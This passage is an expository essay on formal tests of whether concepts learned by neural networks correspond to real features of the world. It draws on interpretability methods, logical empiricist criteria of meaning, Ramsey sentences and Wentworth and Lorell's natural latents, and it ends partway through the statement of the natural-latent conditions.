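# Formal tests for which concepts in a learned model correspond to features of the world

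## The question and the concepts needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. It forms concepts during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of such networks, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across different contexts. Some of a model's concepts correspond to features of the world, while others correspond only partly or not at all. Researchers in philosophy, statistics and machine learning have proposed formal tests that might show which concepts correspond.

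Any current language model can write fluently about temperature, phlogiston and Sherlock Holmes. Temperature is a quantity that physicists measure. Phlogiston is a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed to escape from burning bodies. Their theory was dominant in 1772, according to a summary by the philosopher Paul Thagard quoted in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, and by 1789 the vast majority of chemists had adopted Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. Holmes is a detective whom Arthur Conan Doyle made up. All three concepts help a model predict text. A model without the concept of phlogiston would do badly on a chemistry treatise of 1770, and a model without the concept of Holmes would do badly on a page of Conan Doyle. Usefulness for prediction therefore does not distinguish temperature from the other two. The question is what formal test would treat the three differently.

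### Three questions that come apart

The question is difficult partly because "corresponds to a feature of the world" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the observations fix the concept, so that every model that predicts them adequately has to contain it. It can mean that the concept refers, or names something that exists. It can also mean that a particular network encodes the concept in its internal activity and uses it.

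Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a framework that separates these questions. An observation process turns the world W into data X, and a network turns X into internal activity Z and then into an output Y. M is a simplified image of the world that someone may be able to recover from Z. In their example, a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. W contains the reviewers and their emotions, X is the text, Z is the activity of the neurons, and M is the reviewer's sentiment. Reference depends on what is in W, while use depends on Z and Y in one network. Whether the observations fix a concept depends on X and on all the models that could predict X, so examining a single network can't settle it.

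The answers can differ widely for a concept like Sherlock Holmes. In *Pursuit of Truth*, the philosopher W. V. Quine treats "Camelot is fair" as false because nothing is Camelot. By the same reasoning, every sentence that puts Holmes in Baker Street is false, yet a model that dropped the concept for that reason would predict the stories less accurately. A defender of Holmes could reply that the concept names a real pattern in novels, films and tourist signs. That may be right, but the concept then refers to a character rather than a detective, and the result of a test will depend on which of the two is being tested. Conversely, temperature is real, but a network that learns only from records of chess games doesn't need the concept.

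It is hard to say whether phlogiston corresponds to a feature of the world. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can count as referring to real things. Giving phlogiston partial credit would not by itself show that a test is wrong.

### "Theoretical" does not mean "unreal"

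Philosophers of science call "temperature" and "electron" theoretical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives two accounts of what makes a term theoretical. On the first, it refers to something nobody can observe. On the second, the axioms of a scientific theory determine its meaning, as Newton's laws do for "force". Neither account implies that the thing is made up. Realists hold that electrons exist independently of any theory about them, and instrumentalists usually treat them as useful fictions, but both call "electron" a theoretical term.

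Much depends on what counts as observing. Rudolf Carnap, who also proposed a formal criterion for when theoretical terms have empirical meaning, noted that philosophers use the word "observable" more narrowly than physicists. Physicists call temperature observable because a simple instrument measures it, while philosophers exclude instruments and inference, so for them we observe only where the liquid stands in the thermometer. Carnap thought neither usage was wrong, because in his view observability comes in degrees and people choose where to draw the line.

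The line between observable and latent is easier to draw for a learned model. An observable is a variable whose values the model receives directly, such as a sensor reading or a token (a word or word fragment that a language model takes as input). A latent is a variable that the model adds to explain the observables. Weiskopf, in *Observational concepts*, counts human concepts that perception alone makes available, such as *cat*, as observational. But in a model that receives only tokens, a variable for cats would be latent, just as a variable for electrons would be.

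### Two models with the same predictions

If latents are additions, two modellers might add different ones. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, began with a trivial case in which the words "electron" and "molecule" are switched throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, since some claims about "electrons" are true in one and false in the other, but no experiment distinguishes them. Quine concluded that only the vocabulary had changed. The serious worry is rivals that no reinterpretation of terms can reconcile, and Quine called it an open question whether our overall theory of the world must have one. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list.

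Johannesson's theories are sets of sentences in formal logic, whereas a trained model assigns probabilities. A coin example shows the problem for such models. A box holds two bent coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands heads with probability 0.1. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it twice, and reports the results, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model contains a latent variable C, the identity of the coin. Bob has no concept of a bent coin. In his model, the first toss is fair and the second repeats the first with probability 0.82.

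| Results | Alice: average over the two coins | Bob: second toss copies first |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 | ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| heads, tails | ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.09 | ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| tails, tails | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two models are empirically equivalent, meaning they assign the same probability to everything observable, so no number of such pairs of tosses will favour either. Bob's model uses the first result where Alice's uses the hidden coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that this substitution is always possible with two observables, because either one can serve as the latent that accounts for the connection between them.

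Bob's model contains nothing that Alice could translate as "which coin", so the two models differ in more than their labels. Their case is closer to an example of Henri Poincaré's that Quine discusses in *Pursuit of Truth*. In one theory, space is finite and bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. All possible observations fit this theory as well as they fit ordinary infinite space, but it uses a term, "center of space", that has no counterpart in the ordinary theory. Quine was willing to bar such extra terms as meaningless when the theory that used them was the clumsier one, because they add no more to our predictions than "phlogiston" does. He admitted to vacillating when the two theories were equally simple.

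More data of the right kind can narrow the gap. If the same coin is tossed a third time, the first result alone no longer explains why the second and third tend to agree, so Bob has to keep both earlier results. After many tosses, his record nearly reveals which coin it was. A theorem about natural latents, the main candidate for a formal test, formalizes this observation.

### Measuring information with the coin

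The tests rely on a few quantities from information theory, and the bent coins illustrate all of them. C, X₁ and X₂ are random variables, meaning that each has a set of possible values and a probability for each value.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the variable's possible values and measured in bits. Before any toss the two coins are equally likely, so H(C) is 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(C|X₁), is the average uncertainty about C that remains once X₁ is known. One toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, two tosses leave 0.26, and ten leave about 0.003. Conditional entropy is zero only when the known variable completely determines the other.

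Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty, I(C;X₁) = H(C) − H(C|X₁), which is 0.53 bits here. It is symmetric, so the coin and the toss give the same amount of information about each other. The mutual information between the two tosses is 0.32 bits.

The two tosses share information only through the coin. Given the heads-heavy coin, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as for two unrelated tosses with those odds, and the same rule holds for every other combination of coin and outcomes. X₁ and X₂ depend on each other but become independent once C is known, a property called conditional independence.

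The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose a third modeller, Carol, treats the tosses as fair and unrelated, so she gives each row of the table a probability of 0.25. The divergence of Carol's model from the true distribution is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution and what it would be if the variables were independent. The divergence between Alice's predictions and Bob's is zero, which means they are empirically equivalent.

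### Representations, features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Alice can say what her latent is, but a neural network doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so researchers have to look for them in its activity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a representation as a function that takes a text and returns a vector, a list of *d* numbers. These numbers may be the activity of *d* neurons at some layer of the network. A representation is learned if training shaped it rather than a programmer.

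"Feature" is a looser word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that it can mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of activity, an element returned by a sparse autoencoder, or a node in a network's internal circuits. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the activity that predicts the presence of a concept and also affects what the model does. All of these definitions describe something inside a network. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, instead starts by assuming that true underlying factors generated the data.

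A feature in Anthropic's model Claude responds to many different ways of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers this as a sign of something like conceptual understanding, but grants that a sceptic may accept the correlation and still deny that the feature represents the bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. Here the vehicle is a direction in Claude's activity, and locating it does not settle whether its content is the bridge in San Francisco or a pattern in which words occur together.

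Researchers find vehicles with two main tools. One is a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input from the network's activity. The usual choice is a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activity values. High accuracy shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, typically several times more directions than the activity has dimensions, and rebuilds each vector of activity as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers use this method because there is evidence that networks pack more features into their activity than they have neurons, so that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The directions have no names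 at first, so a person or another model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Such findings vary a good deal in how much they establish. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six strengths of claim, from "some decoder can read the feature" to "the account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to".

### What a good criterion should do

A criterion that accepts everything is worthless, and such criteria are easy to write. Li and colleagues give the example of saying that a network contains a world model whenever some function maps its activity onto some aspect of the world. Every network meets this definition, even one with random weights, because we can pick any function and define the "aspect of the world" as whatever that function returns when the world passes through the observation process and the network. They therefore allow only simple functions,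 such as linear ones on the network's side and humanly describable ones on the world's side. A criterion is trivialised if it turns out to accept every concept, or every concept of a given size, and this has happened in some form to several of the serious candidates.

A test's result should also not depend on how things are described. Temperature cannot be real in Celsius and unreal in Fahrenheit, and swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" should change nothing. The same problem arises in transformers, the design behind today's language models, where each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual axes, so one can rotate the whole space and preserve the computation. The rotation would change the result of a test that inspected single coordinates of the stream, but not of one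 that allowed any linear read-out.

Allowing only simple functions blocks trivial success, but which functions count as simple depends on how the model's activity is described. A linear relation stays linear when the activity's coordinates are rotated, but not when they are replaced with curved ones. Anyone proposing a criterion therefore has to specify which redescriptions count as harmless and defend that choice.

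Small errors should not change a test's result. Ten tosses identify the bent coin almost perfectly, but a test that required zero remaining uncertainty would reject it even after a million tosses. Wentworth and Lorell observe that their condition usually holds only approximately in the interesting cases, so they state it with an error term, measured as a conditional entropy or a KL divergence. They prove that small errors in the assumptions produce only small errors in the conclusion.

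Finally, the test has to be practical to run on a real model. The coin's four possible outcomes fit in a table, but there are far too many possible pages of text to list, so any entropy over them has to be estimated from samples. Methods that trace a network's computation in detail can take too much compute to run on frontier models, according to Barez and colleagues, while less demanding methods such as probes give a coarse picture. The world side of the comparison may be harder still. Nobody has a formula for a reviewer's sentiment, so in practice human labellers judge it. That works for concepts people already have, but a network may also hold concepts for which no human word exists, and a test that depends on labels can't be applied to those.

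## Formal tests of empirical meaning in the philosophy of science

From the 1930s to the 1950s the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, looked for a formal test of empirical meaning that "electron" would pass and "the Absolute" would fail. The Absolute was the British idealists' name for ultimate reality, and the empiricists suspected that sentences about it had no connection with anything observable. Empirical meaning is a weaker property than groundedness, which a learned model's concept has when the observations fix its value. Phlogiston theory had consequences that chemists could check, so "phlogiston" ought to count as meaningful whether or not any observation fixed its value. Even so, empirical meaning proved very hard to define without counting everything as meaningful.

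### Ayer's criterion and Church's refutation

The best-known attempt at a formal test of empirical meaning is in A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. He rejected the stricter requirement that experience could conclusively prove a meaningful statement, because no finite number of observations proves a law such as "arsenic is poisonous". He also rejected requiring that experience could conclusively refute it, because an observation refutes a hypothesis only if we assume that the surrounding conditions were as we thought.

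This works well for claims about unobservable things. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a claim that some substance consists mainly of H₂O molecules. If we add the premise that any such substance boils at 100°C, we can predict that this one will, which we could not predict from the premise alone.

But Ayer had put no limit on the other premises, and Isaiah Berlin saw what followed. Take "The Absolute is lazy" and add "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white". Together they entail "This is white", and neither does so alone. The trick works for practically any sentence, and Ayer conceded in the second edition of 1946 that his criterion was "far too liberal". He replaced it with a definition in two parts:

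- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further one that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic (true by virtue of meaning), directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

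A meaningful statement now had to be either analytic or verifiable in one of these two ways. Berlin's conditional no longer qualified as a premise, because nothing observable follows from it unless a statement about the Absolute has already been admitted.

The logician Alonzo Church, in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949), a two-page review, refuted the new version. His argument, which *What Hempel didn't say about Ayer and Church* (2009) sets out step by step, needs only three observation statements that are logically independent of one another. Let O₁ be "the bell rings", O₂ "the lamp is lit" and O₃ "the paper is red". Let S be "the Absolute is lazy", or any other sentence. Church combined them into one statement, N:

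N = (not O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not S)

1. N is directly verifiable. If the bell rings, the first half of N is false, so the second half must be true and the paper is red. The ringing of the bell does not entail this by itself.
2. N and S together entail that the lamp is lit, because S makes the second half of N false.
3. Suppose that N alone does not entail that the lamp is lit. Then S has added an observational consequence to a directly verifiable premise, so S is indirectly verifiable.
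4. Suppose instead that N alone does entail it. Then each half of N entails it, including "the paper is red and the Absolute is not lazy". The redness of the paper does not entail it alone, so "the Absolute is not lazy" makes the difference and is directly verifiable.

So for any statement S, either S or its negation passes. The lecture notes add that if the negation of a meaningful statement is always meaningful, then S itself passes in either case.

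N is admitted because it links the bell to the paper, and it then links S to the lamp. Ayer required every premise to have some observational content, but a premise with such content can still contain nonsense.

### Carnap's test for single terms

In 1956, Rudolf Carnap proposed a new test, this time for individual terms rather than whole sentences. David Kaplan restates it in *Significance and Analyticity*, a 1959 talk. A scientific theory has postulates T, which contain only theoretical terms, and correspondence rules C, which connect theoretical terms to observation terms. A theoretical term is significant if a sentence with that term as its only non-logical word can be added to T and C to derive an observational prediction that does not follow without that sentence. The derivation may also use a further sentence made up of theoretical terms that have already passed the test. Church's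 trick fails here because N mixes "Absolute" with observation terms.

Kaplan's counterexamples are easier to follow with everyday words in place of his letters. Suppose that magnetised things attract iron filings, acidic things turn litmus pink, and a thing is blessed if and only if it is graced. "Magnetised" passes the test because "everything is magnetised" entails that everything attracts iron filings, and "acidic" passes in the same way. "Blessed" and "graced" rightly fail because they are connected only to each other.

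Kaplan then added two definitions. A thing is *alpha* if it is blessed and something is magnetised, and it is *beta* if it is not blessed or if something is acidic.

- "Everything is alpha" entails that something is magnetised, and so that something attracts filings. "Alpha" passes.
- "Something is alpha" entails that something is blessed. If everything is beta as well, something must be acidic, and so something turns litmus pink. "Beta" passes with the help of "alpha".
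- If something is beta and everything is blessed, then again something is acidic and something turns litmus pink. "Blessed" passes with the help of "beta".

Definitions add no information about the world, yet these two make "blessed" count as empirically meaningful. Kaplan showed that suitable definitions do the same for the terms of almost any theory.

Kaplan also produced the opposite failure by splitting terms. For example, "acidic" can be replaced everywhere with "acidic-A and acidic-B", two new terms that always appear together. "Everything is acidic-A" then predicts nothing, because the litmus rule applies only to things that are also acidic-B, and "acidic-B" fails for the same reason. Kaplan started with a theory whose main terms passed the test, and after he split them no theoretical term passed, although the theory's predictions had not changed.

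Carnap intended the test only for undefined terms, as Kaplan acknowledged, which excludes the defined terms "alpha" and "beta". However, one can instead introduce them as undefined terms and list their two definitions among the postulates. The enlarged theory would still have no extra empirical content, according to an account of analytic truth that Carnap proposed in 1958.

Philosophers have kept repairing the criterion. Jonathan Surovell reviews the repairs in *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication* and thinks the best of them answer the objections they were designed to meet. Richard Creath's 1976 version admits a group of terms at once, provided that no smaller group would qualify, so "acidic-A" and "acidic-B" are admitted together. James Justus doubts that they should be. Physicists distrust redundant quantities, so a test that rejects them may be working properly.

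Peter Achinstein had separately objected that Carnap's verdict on a term could change when someone rewrote the same theory in a logically equivalent form. To solve this, Gerhard Schurz looks for the most economical sets of sentences, drawn from the theory's consequences, that preserve all its observational predictions. He counts a theoretical term as significant only if every such set contains it. A term must therefore unify observations to qualify, which is close to the later idea that real patterns are those that permit a shorter description.

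Surovell's own objection is that all these criteria equate significance with predictive power, but some useful terms add no predictions. His example relies on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than three is the sum of two primes. In the example, a theory predicts a certain reading for any body whose magnitude R is an even number that is the sum of two primes. To derive the prediction for a very large R, a scientist would have to find two primes that add up to it. Surovell then adds a second theoretical quantity, Q, and a rule that gives the same reading whenever R is even and Q is prime. This makes the prediction easier to derive, because checking that one number is prime takes less work than finding two primes with the right sum. If the conjecture is true, Q adds no new predictions and so fails Creath's criterion. Surovell builds a similar case against Schurz's criterion.

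A learned model with limited computing time might keep a concept for the same reason, so a purely predictive test could discard useful concepts. Surovell doubts that any single definition will cover every theory and suggests writing separate ones for particular theories and languages.

### Removing the theoretical terms

Another approach was to ask whether science needs theoretical terms at all. Frank Ramsey described a way of eliminating them in 1929. Consider a theory of magnetism with two postulates: every rod that someone has stroked with a lodestone is magnetised, and every magnetised rod attracts iron filings. Ramsey's method replaces "magnetised" with a variable and puts "there is a property" in front:

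*There is a property t such that every stroked rod has t, and every rod with t attracts filings.*

In general, the Ramsey sentence of a theory Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ), with observation terms O and theoretical terms T, is ∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ). It has the same observational consequences as the original theory, so in this example both imply that every stroked rod attracts filings. The word "magnetised" no longer appears, but the Ramsey sentence still implies that some property takes its place.

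William Craig proved a more radical result in 1953. If a mechanical procedure can recognise a theory's axioms, then there is a second set of axioms, also mechanically recognisable, that uses only observation terms and has the same consequences in those terms. Craig's construction lists every proof from the original theory in a fixed order. Whenever the *n*th proof ends in a sentence A that contains only observation terms, the new set includes the axiom "A and A and … and A", with A repeated *n* times. A mechanical procedure can then test whether a given sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions and checking whether the proof with that number ends in A.

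The bent coins are a small case of this, since the table of four probabilities doesn't mention a coin but predicts the tosses as well as Alice's model does. Being able to remove a latent from a model without making its predictions worse is therefore weak evidence against the latent, because every theoretical term in every such theory can be removed without losing any observational conclusions. Craig's axioms are also a poor replacement for a theory, because there is one for each proof with an observational conclusion, and we need the original theory to find them. On Schurz's account, theoretical terms serve to unify many observations on a small basis, and Craig's axioms lose that unification.

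Carnap used Ramsey's idea to divide a theory into two parts. The Ramsey sentence contains the empirical content, and the Carnap sentence is the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory". As Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* explains, the Carnap sentence has no observational consequences, so it resembles a convention about how to use the theoretical words. Sebastian Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on Empirical Significance*, calls Carnap's criteria for single terms "almost trivial" but argues that another of his approaches, which relies on the Carnap sentence, succeeded. But that approach makes metaphysical sentences analytic instead of meaningless, and so gives up Carnap's original goal.

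### Newman's objection

Structural realists hoped to use Ramsey sentences to state what successful theories get right. They hold that such theories are right about the structure of the unobservable world, even if they are wrong about what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives the example of phlogiston theory, which, like Lavoisier's oxygen theory, treats combustion, respiration and the conversion of a metal to powder by heating as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. If this shared structure is what the older theory got right, a Ramsey sentence looks like a good way to state it, since it keeps the relations and drops the doubtful name "phlogiston".

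The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had already found the difficulty in Bertrand Russell's version of the view in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). In ordinary mathematics, a property is just a set of things, a relation is a set of pairs, and every such set exists, however arbitrary. A claim that *some* property or relation has a given structure is therefore true as long as there are enough things to build it from.

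Four rods are enough to show this.

| Rod | Stroked with a lodestone | Attracts filings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The Ramsey sentence requires a property *t* that all the stroked rods have and that only rods that attract filings have. Of the 16 possible sets of rods, only {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} qualify. The first is the set of stroked rods, which qualifies whenever every stroked rod attracts filings. If a stroked rod doesn't attract filings, no set qualifies. So the Ramsey sentence is true in exactly the cases where the theory's observable prediction is true.

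The theory could also include the postulate that each magnetised rod contains its own particle and that no particle is a rod. In the Ramsey sentence, "particle" and "contains" also become variables. We can satisfy this sentence by taking {1, 2} as the magnetised rods and pairing them with any two objects that aren't rods, such as the Sun and the Eiffel Tower. The new postulate therefore adds only that at least two such objects exist.

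William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman generalised the point in 1985. If a theory is consistent and its observational consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided there are the right number of objects. They concluded that Russell's realism collapses into the view that "all theories with the same observational consequences will be equally true", which would leave Alice and Bob with nothing to disagree about.

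A Ramsey sentence keeps a theory's empirical content, so it fixes more than how many things exist. In the example of the rods, the Ramsey sentence would have been false if rod 2 had failed to attract filings, however many objects there were. Newman's objection concerns the additional content that structural realists hoped to have. Some people summarise his result as showing that a Ramsey sentence fixes only the number of things, which *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists among common confusions.

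John Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but think this content is rich enough for a kind of realism. Ioannis Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi would leave words such as "extended" in place, because they apply to both observable and unobservable things. Demopoulos answers that the Ramsey sentence still amounts to observational content plus a claim about how many things there are. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) argues that treating a Ramsey sentence, or something like it, as a theory's structural content has implausible consequences for which theories count as equivalent.

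The most influential reply comes from David Lewis, who argued in the 1980s that most sets are arbitrary collections, while a few, the natural properties, mark real similarities among their members. If *t* is restricted to natural properties, the truth of the Ramsey sentence once again depends on more than the observations. Suppose rods 1 and 3 attract filings because their magnetic domains are aligned, while rod 2 does so only because its surface is sticky. If no other natural property fits, the restricted Ramsey sentence is false even though every observation agrees with the theory.

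Demopoulos has two objections to using naturalness in this way. People make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and an ordinary theory is meaningful to someone who doesn't believe in natural properties at all. The restriction is also hard to use in a test, because somebody must first supply the natural properties. Lewis expected fundamental physics to identify the perfectly natural ones, and he ranked other properties by how simply they could be defined from these. That might work for temperature. But a test of a model's concepts was supposed to produce something very close to a list of the properties that mark real similarities, and here the test needs that list to begin with.

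Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warned against a trivial definition of a world model, which fails for the reason Newman gave. A related ambiguity arises in work on identifiability when different sets of latent variables fit the same data equally well.

### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

Lewis's ranking depends on the length of definitions, which depends on the words available at the start. Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why the choice of starting words matters. Given some future date, a thing is *grue* if it is green and people examine it before that date, or if it is blue and they do not. It is *bleen* if the colours are swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that people first examine after the date.

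Goodman pointed out that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" as applying to things that are grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it. Logical form alone therefore doesn't favour either vocabulary. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a better record of past use in successful predictions. He called this entrenchment, and it depends on the history of a language rather than on logic.

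We can redescribe the coin tosses similarly. Alice writes down the result of each toss. Dave writes down the first result and whether the second toss matched it. Each can reconstruct the other's record, so neither has more information. The mutual information between Alice's two entries is 0.32 bits, and she looks for a hidden coin to account for it. Dave's first entry is heads half the time, and his second is "matched" with probability 0.82 whatever the first one was. The mutual information between his entries is therefore zero, so he has no correlation to explain with a hidden coin.

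A good reason to prefer Alice's record is that each entry describes a separate physical event, while "matched" describes two. This reason comes from knowledge of how coins work, not from the joint probabilities. The natural latent test starts from a chosen set of observables, so it depends on the same kind of knowledge.

### Whether observation has a boundary

Every criterion so far also assumes that someone can say which terms are observational. Grover Maxwell denied in 1962 that any principled boundary exists. People see things through windows, spectacles, binoculars and microscopes, and each of these differs only slightly from the one before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises one of his points, a person wearing spectacles doesn't observe the page they are reading if observation excludes instruments. But if observation can involve instruments, it is hard to say which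 ones to exclude. Maxwell concluded that the line between observable and unobservable has no bearing on what exists.

Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that "observable" is vague, like "bald", but that a vague word is still usable if it has clear cases on both sides. The moons of Jupiter are observable, because an astronaut close enough could see them without a telescope. An electron in a cloud chamber is unobservable, because physicists see the trail of droplets and infer the particle, much as someone on the ground can see a vapour trail without seeing the aircraft.

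Van Fraassen also separated the boundary between observable and unobservable things from questions of meaning. He held that "particle too small to see" is meaningful and that we should take it literally. Anyone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is right about observable things, and may suspend judgement about the rest. This answers Maxwell's worry about vagueness, but it doesn't explain why the limits of human eyesight should determine what we have reason to believe, and Maxwell's examples still count against van Fraassen's view on that point.

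Lewis had proposed in 1970 to avoid the problem by counting as theoretical the terms that a particular theory introduced, and taking as given the terms that people already understood before it. This division is relative to a theory and does not depend on what people can see. The division between a learned model's observables and its latents is of the same kind. This avoids Maxwell's difficulty for such models, but Goodman's remains because the designers could have encoded the same inputs differently.

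### Stating what a criterion takes as given

Hannes Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, builds these choices into the definition. His criterion has two settings: a set of sentences that people already understand, and a set of probability functions, each representing one rational way to distribute belief. A new sentence A is meaningful relative to these settings if learning A would change the probability of some understood sentence B:

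P(B | A) ≠ P(B), for at least one B and one P in the chosen sets.

Given Alice's probabilities, "This is the heads-heavy coin" meets the criterion, because learning it raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Leitgeb also constructs an example that fails, to show that the criterion doesn't accept everything. He adds a sentence *q* to a simple language and gives it the same probability whichever of the other sentences are true, so learning *q* never changes the probability of any of them.

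The result depends heavily on the second setting. Leitgeb grants that a sentence about the Absolute could be meaningless relative to the beliefs of the logical empiricists but meaningful relative to those of Bradley's followers in Oxford, who might have given a high probability to "if A, then B" for some observable B. This is Berlin's conditional again, but now as an explicit assumption. If we allowed every coherent probability function, one of them would connect A to B for any A that logic alone leaves open, and the criterion would again count all such sentences as meaningful. Leitgeb accepts that his version therefore lacks the authority the empiricists wanted. No one can use it to condemn metaphysics without first justifying the settings.

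It also cannot distinguish temperature from phlogiston or Sherlock Holmes, since all three help with prediction. A criterion for grounded concepts must require more than predictive usefulness, but it needs the same two safeguards. It should specify which variables and probabilities it takes as given, and it should come with an example of a concept it rejects. Kaplan's manoeuvres are a useful way to test the second safeguard, by adding a harmless definition or splitting one concept into two and then checking whether a concept that failed before now passes.

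## Natural latents: the conditions and the translation theorem

Natural latents, the main candidate for a test of grounded concepts, grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis in 2021 to explain why different minds might form the same concepts. A gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the motion of the next gear requires only the first gear's angle of rotation. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have a similarly short summary that contains everything about them that matters far away, human concepts are mostly such summaries, and a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth treated the first two claims as empirical and expected the third to depend partly on theorems.

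The hypothesis is more plausible for some concepts than for others, and a formal test ought to explain why. *A visual guide to natural latents*, an introduction to the mathematics, points out that almost anyone could sort a pile of tulips and sunflowers into two kinds after glancing at a few plants. Few people could work out from a handful of examples what counted as polite in Victorian society, because politeness there depended on a particular social history.

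### Earlier versions: distance and resampling

Before stating the hypothesis, Wentworth gave a mathematical account of abstraction, in which the internal details of two far-apart systems are independent given short summaries of them. A later version compared the physical world to a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. Each layer can lose information about the toaster but cannot add any, so the mutual information between the toaster and successive layers falls towards a limit. Near that limit, each layer passes on almost all the information it receives about the toaster. Wentworth identified abstractions with the information that survives indefinitely. For gas in a sealed box, this would be the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, because chaotic collisions wipe out everything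 else.

The Telephone version had three weaknesses. Its result depended on the chosen sequence of layers and held only in the limit of infinitely many layers. It also didn't show that the surviving information was a short summary, since the theorem holds even when every layer passes on everything.

Another version did not use layers. It started with many variables, such as the motions of the atoms in different patches of a gear, and resampled them indefinitely. Each step picked one variable at random, erased its value, and drew a new one from its probability distribution given all the others. This process preserves information about the gear's speed of rotation, because each new value has to be consistent with the remaining patches, but loses information about the vibrations of individual atoms.

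In a finite system with any noise, no information survives repeated resampling forever. Suppose a system has only two variables, a coin flip and a written record that is wrong one time in ten. Each round of resampling has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, so almost no trace of it remains after a hundred rounds. Wentworth avoided this problem by assuming infinitely many variables, but then it mattered whether the number of variables or the number of rounds went to infinity first.

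Real models have finitely many variables and noisy data, so a usable test has to cover cases where its conditions hold only approximately. Natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, replace the infinite process with two conditions that someone can check on a given probability distribution, each with an error measured in bits.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell start from Alice and Bob's situation with the bent coins. The two agents make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Without knowing which latent Bob uses, Alice wants to know when hers is guaranteed to be a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

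The answer depends on two conditions on a latent Λ.

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ) for every value λ. The error is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution of Λ, X₁ and X₂ from the one in which this independence holds. For two observables it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the mutual information that remains between them given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each observable determines Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who sees only one observable.

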